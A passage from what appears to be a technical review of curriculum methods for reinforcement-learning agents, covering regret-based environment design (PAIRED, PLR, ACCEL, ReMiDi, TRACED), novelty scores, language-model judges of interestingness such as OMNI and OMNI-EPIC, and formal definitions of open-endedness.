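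PAIRED produced better agents than the alternatives available in 2020. Dennis and colleagues tested agents from each method on unfamiliar, human-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five runs. PAIRED's agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained against a generator that minimised their return succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

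The antagonist was also a weakness. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, tried PAIRED on a car-racing game in which the generator draws the track. The generator found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove badly even on these. The tracks gradually became simpler when they should have become harder. On 20 copies of Formula One circuits, agents trained on random tracks did better than agents trained with PAIRED.

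### Searching for tasks instead of designing them

A generator is hard to train because it makes dozens of choices before it learns whether the finished task was any good. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, avoided the problem by generating tasks at random and returning to the useful ones. Their method works with any program that turns a number, the random seed, into a task. Each episode has three steps:

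1. Choose at random between a new task and one from the archive. If the pool of tasks is finite, replay becomes more common as the agent sees more of the pool.
2. Let the agent attempt the task, and train on the attempt.
3. Score the task by the average size of the error in the agent's value function during the attempt, and store the score with the time.

The probability of replaying a task is

(1 − ρ) × (share based on its score) + ρ × (share based on the time since the agent last played it)

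The first share depends only on a task's rank and is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). On the main benchmark, ρ and β were both 0.1. At that β, the second-ranked task gets 1/1,024 of the top task's weight, so nearly all the score-based practice goes to one task for as long as it ranks first. The second share brings back tasks whose scores are out of date. The method improved on uniform sampling only when it used both shares.

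They tested replay on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 100 unseen ones, with ten runs per game. Compared with uniform sampling, replay raised the average test return by 28%, while a learning-progress curriculum based on the work of Matiisen and colleagues raised it by 3%. Replay nearly tripled the return in the game BigFish, which accounts for about 12 of the 28 percentage points, and hardly changed it in several other games. In an experiment with mazes full of obstructions, an agent that replayed 6,000 levels did better on unseen ones than an agent that sampled uniformly from about 4 billion.

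Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel had no theory to explain these results. A year later, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues supplied one by treating replay as a game between the agent and two teachers, one that picks high-regret tasks from the archive and one that draws new tasks at random. At equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most 2(1 − q) times the range of possible returns, where q is the share of episodes that come from the archive. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the episodes are replays, the bound is 1, which every policy satisfies.

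The excess disappears if the agent plays new tasks only to score them and never trains on them. This version, called robust PLR, learns from less data but did better in the experiments. In car racing, it drove the Formula One circuits significantly better than the original method after half as many training updates. In mazes, both versions overtook PAIRED well before 250 million steps, although PAIRED had trained for 3 billion. Recent systems, including the one in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), still sample tasks with the same replay rule.

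### Two stand-ins for regret

The theory requires the archive to rank tasks by regret, which the size of the value function's errors does not measure. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues tried two replacements for error size. Both start from V(sₜ), the return the agent's value function predicts from its state at step t.

Positive value loss counts only the steps from which the attempt went better than predicted:

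(1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ), where δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

Here T is the length of the attempt, rₖ is the reward at step k and γ is the discount factor. The quantity δₖ measures how much better step k turned out than the value function had predicted, and λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is highly biased, because it depends on what the current policy achieves.

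Maximum Monte Carlo compares the prediction with the highest return the agent has ever got on the task:

(1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ))

The table applies both to the six tasks from the first section, assuming that an accurate value function predicts the success rate p until the attempt ends, that there is no discounting, and that practice could raise the success rate to 1 on every task except the coin flip. Positive value loss then averages p(1−p), and maximum Monte Carlo is 1 − p for any task the agent has solved at least once.

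| Task | Success rate | True regret | Maximum Monte Carlo | Positive value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect wood | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B. Collect five pieces of wood | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| C. Make a stone pickaxe | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| D. Collect wood, then place a table | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| E. Find a diamond | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F. Guess a hidden coin flip | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

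Choosing by true regret means choosing E, the diamond, even though the agent has never found one and may be far from being able to. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) makes the general point that a high-regret task may not help an agent learn.

The stand-ins avoid E by mistake. The agent has never found a diamond, so R_max is 0 and the estimate is the same as for an impossible task. Maximum Monte Carlo then selects C, which seems sensible, but it ranks the coin flip second. It does worse on a task where the agent succeeds by luck once in twenty attempts, whatever it does. One success sets R_max to 1, and from then on the task scores 0.95, above C. Positive value loss ranks the coin flip first. Luck also inflates PAIRED's estimate, which subtracts the protagonist's average from the antagonist's best attempt. With four attempts each, the coin flip gets an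 average estimated regret of about 0.44.

Later experiments found that neither stand-in tracks true regret well, so in the methods that follow, a "high-regret" task is usually one on which the value function made large errors.

### Editing the tasks that score well

Random search rarely finds an intricate maze, and it gets less efficient as the number of possible mazes grows. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, combined replay with the evolutionary approach of POET. Their method, ACCEL, starts with simple tasks such as empty rooms and then repeats these steps:

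1. It samples a task from the archive, favouring high scores, and trains the agent on it.
2. It makes a few random changes to the task, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal.
3. The agent attempts the edited task without training on it, and ACCEL scores the attempt by positive value loss.
4. If the score is high enough, the edited task enters the archive.

It also sometimes samples and scores new tasks from the generator, as in robust PLR. The method assumes that similar tasks have similar regret, so that small changes to one useful task lead to others. Some edits change the solution, while others change only what the agent sees along the way. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that both kinds keep the agent from memorising particular mazes.

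In a procedurally generated maze of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for robust PLR's. Agents trained with PAIRED or on random mazes failed. The table compares ACCEL on the two-legged walker with robust PLR and with the neighbour-based learning-progress method of Portelas and colleagues. It gives the share of attempts in which the agents crossed each test terrain, averaged over ten runs.

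| Test terrain | Robust PLR | Learning progress | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Gaps | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Rough ground | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Stairs (never in training) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Extremely challenging mixtures | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The last row uses POET's three thresholds for stumps, gaps and roughness, with new terrain for every attempt. ACCEL's archive included more and more courses this hard over time, although nothing in the method rewards novelty or large obstacles. ACCEL used under 0.5% of the simulated steps that POET used (0.05% according to the paper's introduction), and it trained one agent instead of a population. That agent was weaker than POET's specialists on their own courses. Its success rates were low on six courses modelled on ones that POET had solved, though nine of ten runs completed at least one of them at least once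 in 100 attempts.

A further test separated the effect of editing from the effect of the easy start. Adding edits to robust PLR improved the results in both environments. On the walker, starting from simple terrain mattered more than editing, which fits what Gilewicz and colleagues later found on one of their walking robots.

### Regret that practice cannot remove

The guarantee for minimax regret assumes that one policy can succeed at every solvable task. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when this assumption is false. In its simplest game, the agent pulls one of 64 levers. The correct lever gives a reward of 1 and the others give −1. In some tasks the agent can see which lever is correct. In the rest the answer is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10.

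When the answer is hidden, the agent can do no better than guess, which loses 9.69 on average. The best policy for that particular task would pull the correct lever and earn 10, so the regret is 19.69. When the answer is visible, even an agent that always pulls a wrong lever has a regret of only 2. A curriculum that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing hidden-answer tasks, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them. Guessing at random on every task is a minimax regret policy, because no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

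*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides the expected regret on a mixture of tasks into the agent's shortfall against the best single policy for the mixture and the irreducible regret that remains even under that policy. In the lever game, the hidden-answer tasks have a shortfall of 0 and an irreducible regret of 19.69. The regret on the coin flip depends on whether the random seed fixes the outcome. If the coin is flipped anew on every attempt, no policy wins more than half the time, so the regret is 0. If the seed fixes the outcome, the best policy for that seed always names the right face, so the regret is 0.5. In that case, the coin flip's score of 0.5 under maximum Monte Carlo is correct, even though practice on the task is useless.

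Beukman and colleagues' answer is an algorithm called ReMiDi, which plays the regret game in rounds:

1. Train the agent on the highest-regret tasks until it stops improving.
2. Fix its behaviour in every situation that can arise in those tasks.
3. Remove those tasks from the pool, along with any that the agent can't tell apart from them.
4. Train on the highest-regret tasks that remain, and repeat.

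They proved that each round keeps the regret on earlier tasks the same and never raises the worst-case regret on the remaining ones. In practice, they gave each round a fixed number of steps, because it is hard to tell when training has reached an equilibrium.

Robust PLR was given the exact regret of every task, to show that the problem lies in regret itself and not in poor estimates of it. In the lever game, it trained almost entirely on tasks with hidden answers and failed when the answer was visible. ReMiDi solved every visible task and guessed as well as robust PLR on the hidden ones. The pattern was similar for four simulated robots. Some tasks required walking under disturbances, and others required an arbitrary action that the robot had no way of knowing. Robust PLR trained mostly on the second kind. In a later walking test, the ant-shaped robot's average return was −50 with robust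 PLR and 257 with ReMiDi.

Beukman and colleagues built these environments to have a lot of irreducible regret, which they say has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. They suggest that crude estimates of regret may even help, because such estimates track true regret less closely. ReMiDi also requires determining whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier set of tasks. The researchers could compute this exactly in their test environments, but in a large open-ended world the agent would probably have to learn it.

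### Adding novelty

A curriculum based on regret can also keep choosing tasks that resemble one another. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) added a measure of novelty, CENIE, based on what the agent experiences in a task. Unlike the novelty measures in POET and Enhanced POET, it needs neither a list of terrain settings nor a population of agents.

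The method keeps a record of the situations and actions from the agent's recent training and fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to it. When the agent attempts a candidate task, each pair x of situation and action has a probability density under this mixture. The novelty of the task is

−(1/n) Σ log density(x)

over the n pairs in the attempt, so tasks that lead the agent into unusual situations score high. The probability of replaying a task is then α times its share by novelty plus (1 − α) times its share by estimated regret.

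Among the six tasks, this would probably favour C over B, since collecting more wood mostly repeats familiar situations and making a pickaxe doesn't. It wouldn't help with E, which would look familiar because an agent that never gets near a diamond spends its attempts in familiar places.

In five runs on mazes, adding CENIE improved robust PLR on seven of eight test mazes and ACCEL on all eight. On the 51-by-51 maze, it raised robust PLR from under 10% to nearly 50%, about the same as ACCEL, but made little difference to ACCEL. On the walker, ACCEL with CENIE did better than ACCEL alone on five of six terrains and equally well on the sixth. Agents trained with CENIE also visited a wider range of situations. Teoh and colleagues projected these situations onto a plane divided into cells and measured the share of cells occupied. Adding CENIE raised this share from 43.4% to 55.3% for robust PLR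 and from 42.5% to 47.6% for ACCEL. These figures are rough because the projection distorts distances.

In car racing, CENIE matched or beat every other method on all 20 circuits. The total estimated regret in its archive was equal to or slightly higher than in robust PLR's, although CENIE gave regret less weight. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to the value function making its largest errors in situations the agent has seldom met. If so, positive value loss already measured novelty to some extent.

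### Adding transition errors and effects on other tasks

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, kept ACCEL's cycle of replay and editing and changed the score. They break regret down into several parts and argue that positive value loss captures only one, the error in predicted returns. Another part depends on how well the agent can predict what its actions will do. TRACED therefore trains a network to predict the next observation and adds its average error over the attempt:

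difficulty = positive value loss + α × average transition error

TRACED then adds a term for the effect of practice on other tasks, called co-learnability. The co-learnability of task i is the average fall in difficulty, after the agent practises i, of the tasks it replays in the next round. Pappalardo and colleagues later used a language model to predict such effects in advance. TRACED measures them during training, which takes less computation but is less precise, because it credits every task in a round with the same improvement. The replay rule ranks tasks by difficulty plus β times co-learnability.

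The transition error shares a weakness with Schmidhuber's first curious agents, which kept returning to anything random. Although TRACED's test environments are largely predictable, multiplying the error's weight α by 100 cut the average success rate on twelve test mazes from 0.70 to 0.07.

The table shows what each part contributed after 10,000 training updates, in five runs. The maze figures are success rates, and the walker figures are average returns on six terrains, where 300 is close to perfect.

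| Score | Mazes | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss and transition error | 0.50 | 78 |
| Positive value loss and co-learnability | 0.60 | 62 |
| All three | 0.70 | 90 |

ACCEL, which uses positive value loss alone, averaged 50 on the walker. In mazes, Cho and colleagues report that TRACED succeeded 22% more often than ACCEL at the same number of updates, which implies a success rate of about 0.57 for ACCEL if the runs are comparable. In that case, only the combination of the two additions clearly helped in mazes, and neither helped much by itself. The standard errors are up to 0.10 for mazes and 18 for the walker, so most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be chance. TRACED took only about 6% more training time than ACCEL.

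Three of these groups tested ACCEL on the 51-by-51 maze, and their results differ widely. Parker-Holder and colleagues reported 53%, Teoh and colleagues about 50%, and Cho and colleagues 20%. Cho and colleagues ran half as many simulations in parallel, so their agents had less experience per update. TRACED scored 27% in their experiments, which is higher than their ACCEL result but about half of the original one. The gap between their two figures is also much smaller than the standard deviations or errors they report (23 and 25 points).

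### Tasks that the stand-ins miss

All of these scores still rely on positive value loss, which rises when the agent does better than predicted. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that the agent usually does worse than predicted on a hard task, so positive value loss can miss such tasks. Maximum Monte Carlo can also miss the hardest tasks, because it needs at least one good attempt, which is unlikely on them.

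Their replacement, maximised negative advantage, detects when an attempt was going well before it failed. At each step, it takes the highest return that the value function predicted from then on, counting rewards already collected, and subtracts the return the agent went on to get. If an agent picks up a key, its predicted return rises, and if it then fails to open the door, the difference counts as regret. In a deterministic world with an accurate value function, this estimate never exceeds the true regret when measured from the start of the attempt. A learned value function can be too optimistic about impossible tasks, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any task the agent has never solved. E would therefore still score zero. The coin flip would keep a positive score, because the value function predicts 0.5 and the agent loses half the time.

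They tested the measure on mazes in which a locked door sometimes blocks the only route to the goal. Only a small share of random mazes require the key, so a curriculum has to find them. Robust PLR did very badly with either of the older stand-ins, but with the new measure it was the best of the replay methods.

As the mazes grew from 13 by 13 squares to 21 by 21, replay found fewer useful ones, and Mead and colleagues returned to a learned generator like PAIRED's. Their generator builds each part of the maze just before the agent sees it, so it can receive a reward for each part as the agent explores. PAIRED's generator received a reward only after the agents had tried the complete maze. In the larger mazes, the new method did substantially better than replay or editing, but training took about four times as long.

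## Defining and judging interestingness, from 2023

Plain learning progress ranked task B, a minor variation on a mastered skill, above the stone pickaxe. This is a serious fault in a large world, where such variations never run out. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging cutlery. Every arrangement is slightly new and learnable, so the agent may never move on to other tasks.

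Adding a formula for novelty helps only until something exploits it. If novelty is the distance between the numbers that describe two tasks, collecting 500 pieces of wood is very far from collecting five, and a generator can get a high score by raising the number. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They list many earlier methods that they think have this problem, including novelty search, which an agent can satisfy with trivial solutions that differ only on the surface.

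Zhang and colleagues therefore gave up on formulas and used a language model to judge interestingness. People write a great deal about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on that text should have picked up some of their judgement. Zhang and colleagues do not define interestingness precisely, and they compare recognising it to US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it".

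### How OMNI weights its tasks

OMNI first scores every task by learning progress, using the two running averages and the reweighting of Kanitscheider and colleagues without their exploration bonus. It adds one correction, because the reweighting undervalues any task that an agent often completes by accident. OMNI therefore measures how often a policy that acts at random succeeds, and replaces the agent's success rate p with

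(p − p_random) / (1 − p_random)

Suppose random play succeeds at a task 40% of the time and the agent has improved from 40% to 60%. Without the correction, the reweighted progress is 0.07. With it, the success rate goes from 0 to 0.33 and the reweighted progress is 0.82. Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with ten runs of each version. The agent learned more tasks with the correction than without it.

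The correction makes the coin flip, task F, a bigger problem. Random play wins half the time, so the corrected rate is 0, where the reweighting is most sensitive. If luck moves the agent's smoothed success rate from 0.50 to 0.52, the change counts as 0.27 instead of 0.007. That is nearly as much as the 0.29 for real improvement on the stone pickaxe.

The language model then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones:

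1. OMNI takes the task with the highest success rate that it has not yet sorted and adds it to the interesting list.
2. The language model reads this list and picks out which of the remaining tasks are boring in comparison.
3. OMNI repeats both steps until it has sorted every task.
4. It multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

Of the six tasks, A has the highest success rate, so it goes on the list first, and the language model should then mark B as boring. If the weights were proportional to the plain change in success rate, B's weight would fall from 0.15 to 0.00015, and C would get two thirds of the practice and D one third. This would correct the error in B's weight under plain learning progress.

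Whether D is judged interesting depends on how the designer divided up the tasks. The list contains no separate task for placing a table, so D seems to introduce a new action. If the list also included "place a table" with a success rate of 0.90, D would be a combination of two mastered tasks, and a language model that followed the examples in one of OMNI's prompts would label it boring. E still gets no practice, because the judge's verdict is multiplied by the agent's progress, which is zero on E.

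### What the experiments tested

Zhang and colleagues removed enemies and hunger from Crafter, leaving 15 tasks that they considered interesting, such as placing a table or collecting a diamond. They added 90 repetitive tasks, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that they defined as out of reach, which the agent automatically failed. Under uniform sampling, 91% of attempts were therefore at impossible tasks.

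They also ran tests in BabyAI and AI2-THOR. BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent follows instructions such as "pick up some object, then open some door". Four basic types of instruction, combined in chains of one to five, make 1,364 tasks. AI2-THOR is a simulated three-dimensional kitchen with an unlimited number of possible tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen.

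| Tasks | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and repetitive (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR (unlimited) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agents were also more reliable, with an average success rate of 0.78 on the interesting tasks, compared with 0.52 for learning progress and 0.10 for uniform sampling. They learned roughly 68 of the repetitive tasks, compared with about 46 under learning progress, even though OMNI had cut the weight of such tasks a thousandfold. Practising varied tasks may have taught the agents skills that the repetitive tasks also require. The gain in BabyAI is consistent across runs but small, since even OMNI's agents learned fewer than 1% of the tasks.

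In OMNI's kitchen experiment, GPT-4 also invented the tasks. Given the tasks the agent did well and those it could not yet do, GPT-4 suggested three more and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. When the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and locating the coffee machine. The two baselines drew random tasks that could require up to ten conditions in sequence. Many of OMNI's tasks were probably much easier, and Zhang and colleagues scored the agents only on tasks already sampled in training. The 13 tasks learned are therefore as much evidence that GPT-4 can suggest feasible tasks as that it can suggest interesting ones.

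The Crafter result raises a different problem, because the designers decided in advance what was boring and wrote that decision into the prompt. In one of the prompt's three worked examples, all from the same game, an agent that could collect wood should regard collecting two or three pieces as uninteresting. The prompt for BabyAI included the explanation that recombinations of mastered tasks are not interesting. Zhang and colleagues then compared the language model with an oracle that supplied ideal verdicts, and found almost no difference in how well the agents learned. This shows that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could apply a rule from a few examples, but it is weaker evidence that they had absorbed what people find interesting.

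In two variants of the Crafter experiment, the boring tasks were compounds ("collect wood and make stone pickaxe") or synonyms ("gather wood" for "collect wood"). OMNI again beat learning progress and uniform sampling. A synonym is redundant because it has the same success condition as the original task, but formulas that compare task descriptions could easily miss this.

Repetition is sometimes useful, however. Collecting smaller amounts of wood prepared Pappalardo and colleagues' agent to hold 64 pieces. OMNI would probably have rejected those smaller tasks as boring once the agent could collect one piece. The Crafter experiments could not have revealed this mistake, because none of their boring tasks was a necessary step toward anything valuable.

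### Environments written as code

OMNI chose tasks within worlds that people had built. Its successor writes the worlds too. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write Python programs for a physics simulator, so that a task could involve bridges, moving platforms, buttons or balls without anyone listing these in advance. The system starts with three task descriptions in its archive and repeats these steps:

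1. It picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones that agents failed to learn. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be learnable and interestingly different.
2. A language model writes the code for the world, the reward, the end of the episode and a test for success. If the code does not run, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
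3. A second check of interest compares the finished task with its nearest neighbours in the archive. The system discards the task if the language model finds it uninteresting.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
5. If the agent fails, the language model revises the code, for example by simplifying the world. After a limited number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

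Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks in the first step so that earlier tasks can serve as stepping stones. A task is more likely to be learnable if it extends something that an agent can already do. They include the second check because the model that proposes a task sees only a small part of the archive. They also argue that a language model can judge a task more easily than it can invent one.

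To see what tasks the system would invent, Faldor and colleagues ran it for 200 iterations without training any agents, and assumed that every task was solvable. The seed tasks had no moving objects, but later ones had moving platforms, levers and targets. The tasks formed groups, such as kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing difficult ground. Some tasks within a group were so similar that a stricter judge might have called them boring. For example, several involved fetching an object and bringing it back, and differed in the setting, the number of objects or the time limit (three or five minutes).

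Five shorter runs included training agents to control a simulated robot that could move, turn and jump. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the second check removed one. After agents had crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned to cross it. An agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the pushing. After another agent failed an obstacle course, the system made one with fewer obstacles. The archive of failures thus partly served as a difficulty filter.

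Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. One had no archive, and the other had no judgement of interest, either in the instructions for inventing tasks or afterwards. They used a language model to turn each task's description and code into a list of numbers, projected the lists onto a plane divided into cells, and counted the cells that each version filled. By their statistical test, the full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version. But they ran each version only three times, and an exact two-sided form of that test cannot give a p-value below 0.1 with so few runs. The measure also detects differences in text and code, which need not be differences in the skills the tasks require.

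Their other measure extends the count from Enhanced POET, which rises whenever the system creates a new task of suitable difficulty and later solves it. The extended count also requires a language model to judge the task interesting compared with those already solved. Over five runs of each version, the full system scored significantly higher, and its count was still rising at the end. The higher score is less impressive than it sounds, because the full system also selects tasks for a language model's approval, and the version without a judge was not instructed to seek it.

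The system's judgments of success are also uncertain. When 50 people assessed whether agents had completed their tasks, they agreed with the generated success tests 72.7% of the time. Each agent specialised in one task, and Faldor and colleagues did not test whether training on the invented tasks improved performance on any others. The experiments therefore show that a judge of interestingness makes a collection of tasks more varied, but not whether that variety makes an agent more capable.

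### Do language models choose as people do?

Both systems rely on the assumption that a language model's choice of what to learn next resembles a person's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player freely picks one of six potions as a goal, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe was right. Some recipes contain hints about others. Players then take a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the rest.

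The 175 human players got no extra pay for learning, but most explored widely. They found recipes gradually, then often rehearsed them in a fixed rotation. Their average success rate was 40% during the game and 64% in the test on the six potions. Five language models each played a text version of the game 50 times.

- GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse in the test, because they tended to find one recipe and keep repeating it.
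- Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, although it did much better when the potions became acrobatic moves.
- Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, also succeeded less often than people did.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human choices and was nearly perfect on the six potions in the test, but it spread its attempts less evenly over the goals than people did.

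Most of the models favoured easy potions more than people did, and most preferred the potion at the top of the list. Runs of the same model were also much more alike than different people were. Molinaro and colleagues asked some of the models to reason step by step or to act as a university student in the experiment, but neither change consistently made the models' choices more like people's. The main conclusions held when the researchers replaced the potions with invented words, and when GPT-5.4 played the same on-screen game as the people.

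How much this matters for OMNI depends on how OMNI uses the model. Molinaro and colleagues' models were choosing for themselves, whereas OMNI gives the model a list of what another agent can do and explicitly asks for different skills. It also multiplies the model's judgment by learning progress, which falls to zero for a recipe that the agent keeps brewing successfully. The combination would therefore prevent GPT-5's most conspicuous mistake, but it would protect less against a preference for whatever comes first on a list, since that would distort the judgments themselves.

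A good judge of interestingness doesn't have to choose tasks as people do. An artificial agent may learn best from tasks that would bore a person, and Molinaro and colleagues accept that matching human choices is not always desirable. Matching them matters most if the designer wants the agent to learn skills that people value. The lack of variety between runs is a concern either way, because a thousand judgements from one model may be no more informative than one.

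Zhang and colleagues also warned that a task generator trained to get high ratings from their judge might learn to produce tasks that the judge rates highly and people do not. They proposed to keep correcting the judge with human feedback, as companies do when they train chatbots. Neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC trained a generator against its judge, so their experiments do not test this risk.

### Definitions that depend on an observer

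Some researchers used language models to judge interestingness, while others tried to define it. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) began with a process that produces items over time, such as goals, policies or environments. An observer, which can be a person or an algorithm, considers the process open-ended if, after any time t, it produces an item that is new to that observer.

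This definition admits some dull processes. A program that tells an agent to count to 10, then 11, then 12 never runs out of distinct goals, and neither does one that sets a robot ever higher target speeds that never quite reach its maximum. Sigaud and colleagues suggest requiring either an observer who accepts only items that are "interestingly new" or a process that keeps producing new kinds of goal as well as new goals. They concede that the kinds of goal could also vary in trivial ways. The definition also requires a process to continue for ever, so nobody can confirm by watching that a process satisfies it.

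Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, replaced the word "new" with a measurable quantity. An observer tries to predict the items a system produces, which they call artifacts. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E be the average over anything random. A system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

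Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty requires that, for an observer who stops watching, every artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability requires that an observer who watches for longer can predict each future artifact better. They illustrate the conditions with a television that shows random noise. At first the observer learns how often each shade appears. After that, every picture is equally unpredictable, so the novelty condition fails. If somebody keeps switching the television to a new and unrelated kind of noise, the observer keeps being surprised, but watching earlier channels doesn't help to predict later ones, so the learnability condition fails.

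The definition also excludes the counting program. Once an observer works out the rule, they can predict every later goal, so none of those goals is novel.

Hughes and colleagues define what is interesting by the observer's choice of error measure. A research student reading papers cares about the method and not the font, so only errors about the method count. The same system can therefore be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A mouse cannot learn anything from a series of aircraft designs, an engineering student finds them both surprising and instructive, and an alien who knows more about flight might find nothing new in them. Open-endedness also depends on the observer's memory. A person who reads ever harder encyclopaedia articles eventually forgets the early ones, which makes the later ones harder to follow. A neural network that forgets old tasks is limited in the same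 way.

Some pointless processes meet both conditions. One example is a number that moves up or down by 1 at random at every step, which offers nothing to discover. The best prediction of a later value is the latest number seen, and after t steps the average squared error for step T is T − t. An observer who has seen 10 steps has an error of 10 for step 20 and 20 for step 30, so there is always a later step that is less predictable. After 15 steps, the error for step 20 falls to 5, so seeing more steps makes the same step more predictable. A curriculum whose terrain settings drifted at random could meet the conditions in the same way.

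Applying the conditions to a single candidate task is also difficult. A task can be scored for novelty because the current model's error is available, and the density measure of Teoh and colleagues is an estimate of this kind. Scoring it for learnability requires the error the model would have after more experience, which can be found only by getting that experience. The conditions describe whole sequences and don't rank the possible next items. Hughes and colleagues suggest guiding the system with a built-in stand-in for the human observer, and they give OMNI's language model as an example. The definition therefore clarifies what OMNI's judge should estimate but does not replace the judge.

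### Information that raises reward

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They therefore drop the outside observer and use reward to decide which information matters. Their definition covers only bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions without knowing each one's average reward.

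They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level as the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to choose actions that earn that much on average:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing an action A whose average reward is at least ρ

Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and the mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much the choice of action reflects those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, keeps growing in proportion to the time spent.

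Most familiar bandits fail this test. With eight levers, an agent never needs more than the three bits that identify the best lever, however large the rewards are. With infinitely many unrelated levers, it needs at most enough bits to identify one of the levers it has tried, which is about 20 after a million attempts. The agent could learn much more, such as the exact payoff of every lever it has pulled, but this would not help it choose.

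Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that passes. It has infinitely many items, each with a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent may take any finite set of items at once, and its reward is their total value plus noise. Because the mean is negative, taking an unknown item lowers the reward on average. But about 16% of items have a positive value, and an agent that knows an item's value can take it only when it is positive, which adds about 0.08 to the reward on average. To get an average reward of 10, an agent therefore has to learn the values of about 120 items, and it can always gain more by learning about others.

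Thompson sampling, a standard method, fails here because it draws a plausible value for every item and takes all those that look good, and an endless row contains infinitely many of them. An agent that considers only the first 100 items avoids this problem but stops improving. Zhu and Van Roy proved that an agent succeeds if it gradually considers more of the row, at a suitable rate.

Zhu and Van Roy point out that somebody has to supply that schedule, which leaves the curriculum designer's question unanswered. Their items are interchangeable until the agent tries them, so it doesn't matter which ones come next, whereas an agent that needs a pickaxe to get a diamond has to get the pickaxe first. They also leave for future work environments in which the agent's situation changes, which include almost every environment discussed so far.

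### Predicting progress before paying for it

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) treats the learner itself as the observer who judges what is interesting. It starts from Schmidhuber's older idea that something is interesting if it helps a system compress its data. A system that discovers a regularity can store the same observations in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is its compression progress. Like the reward that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, compression progress fades for both random noise and familiar material.

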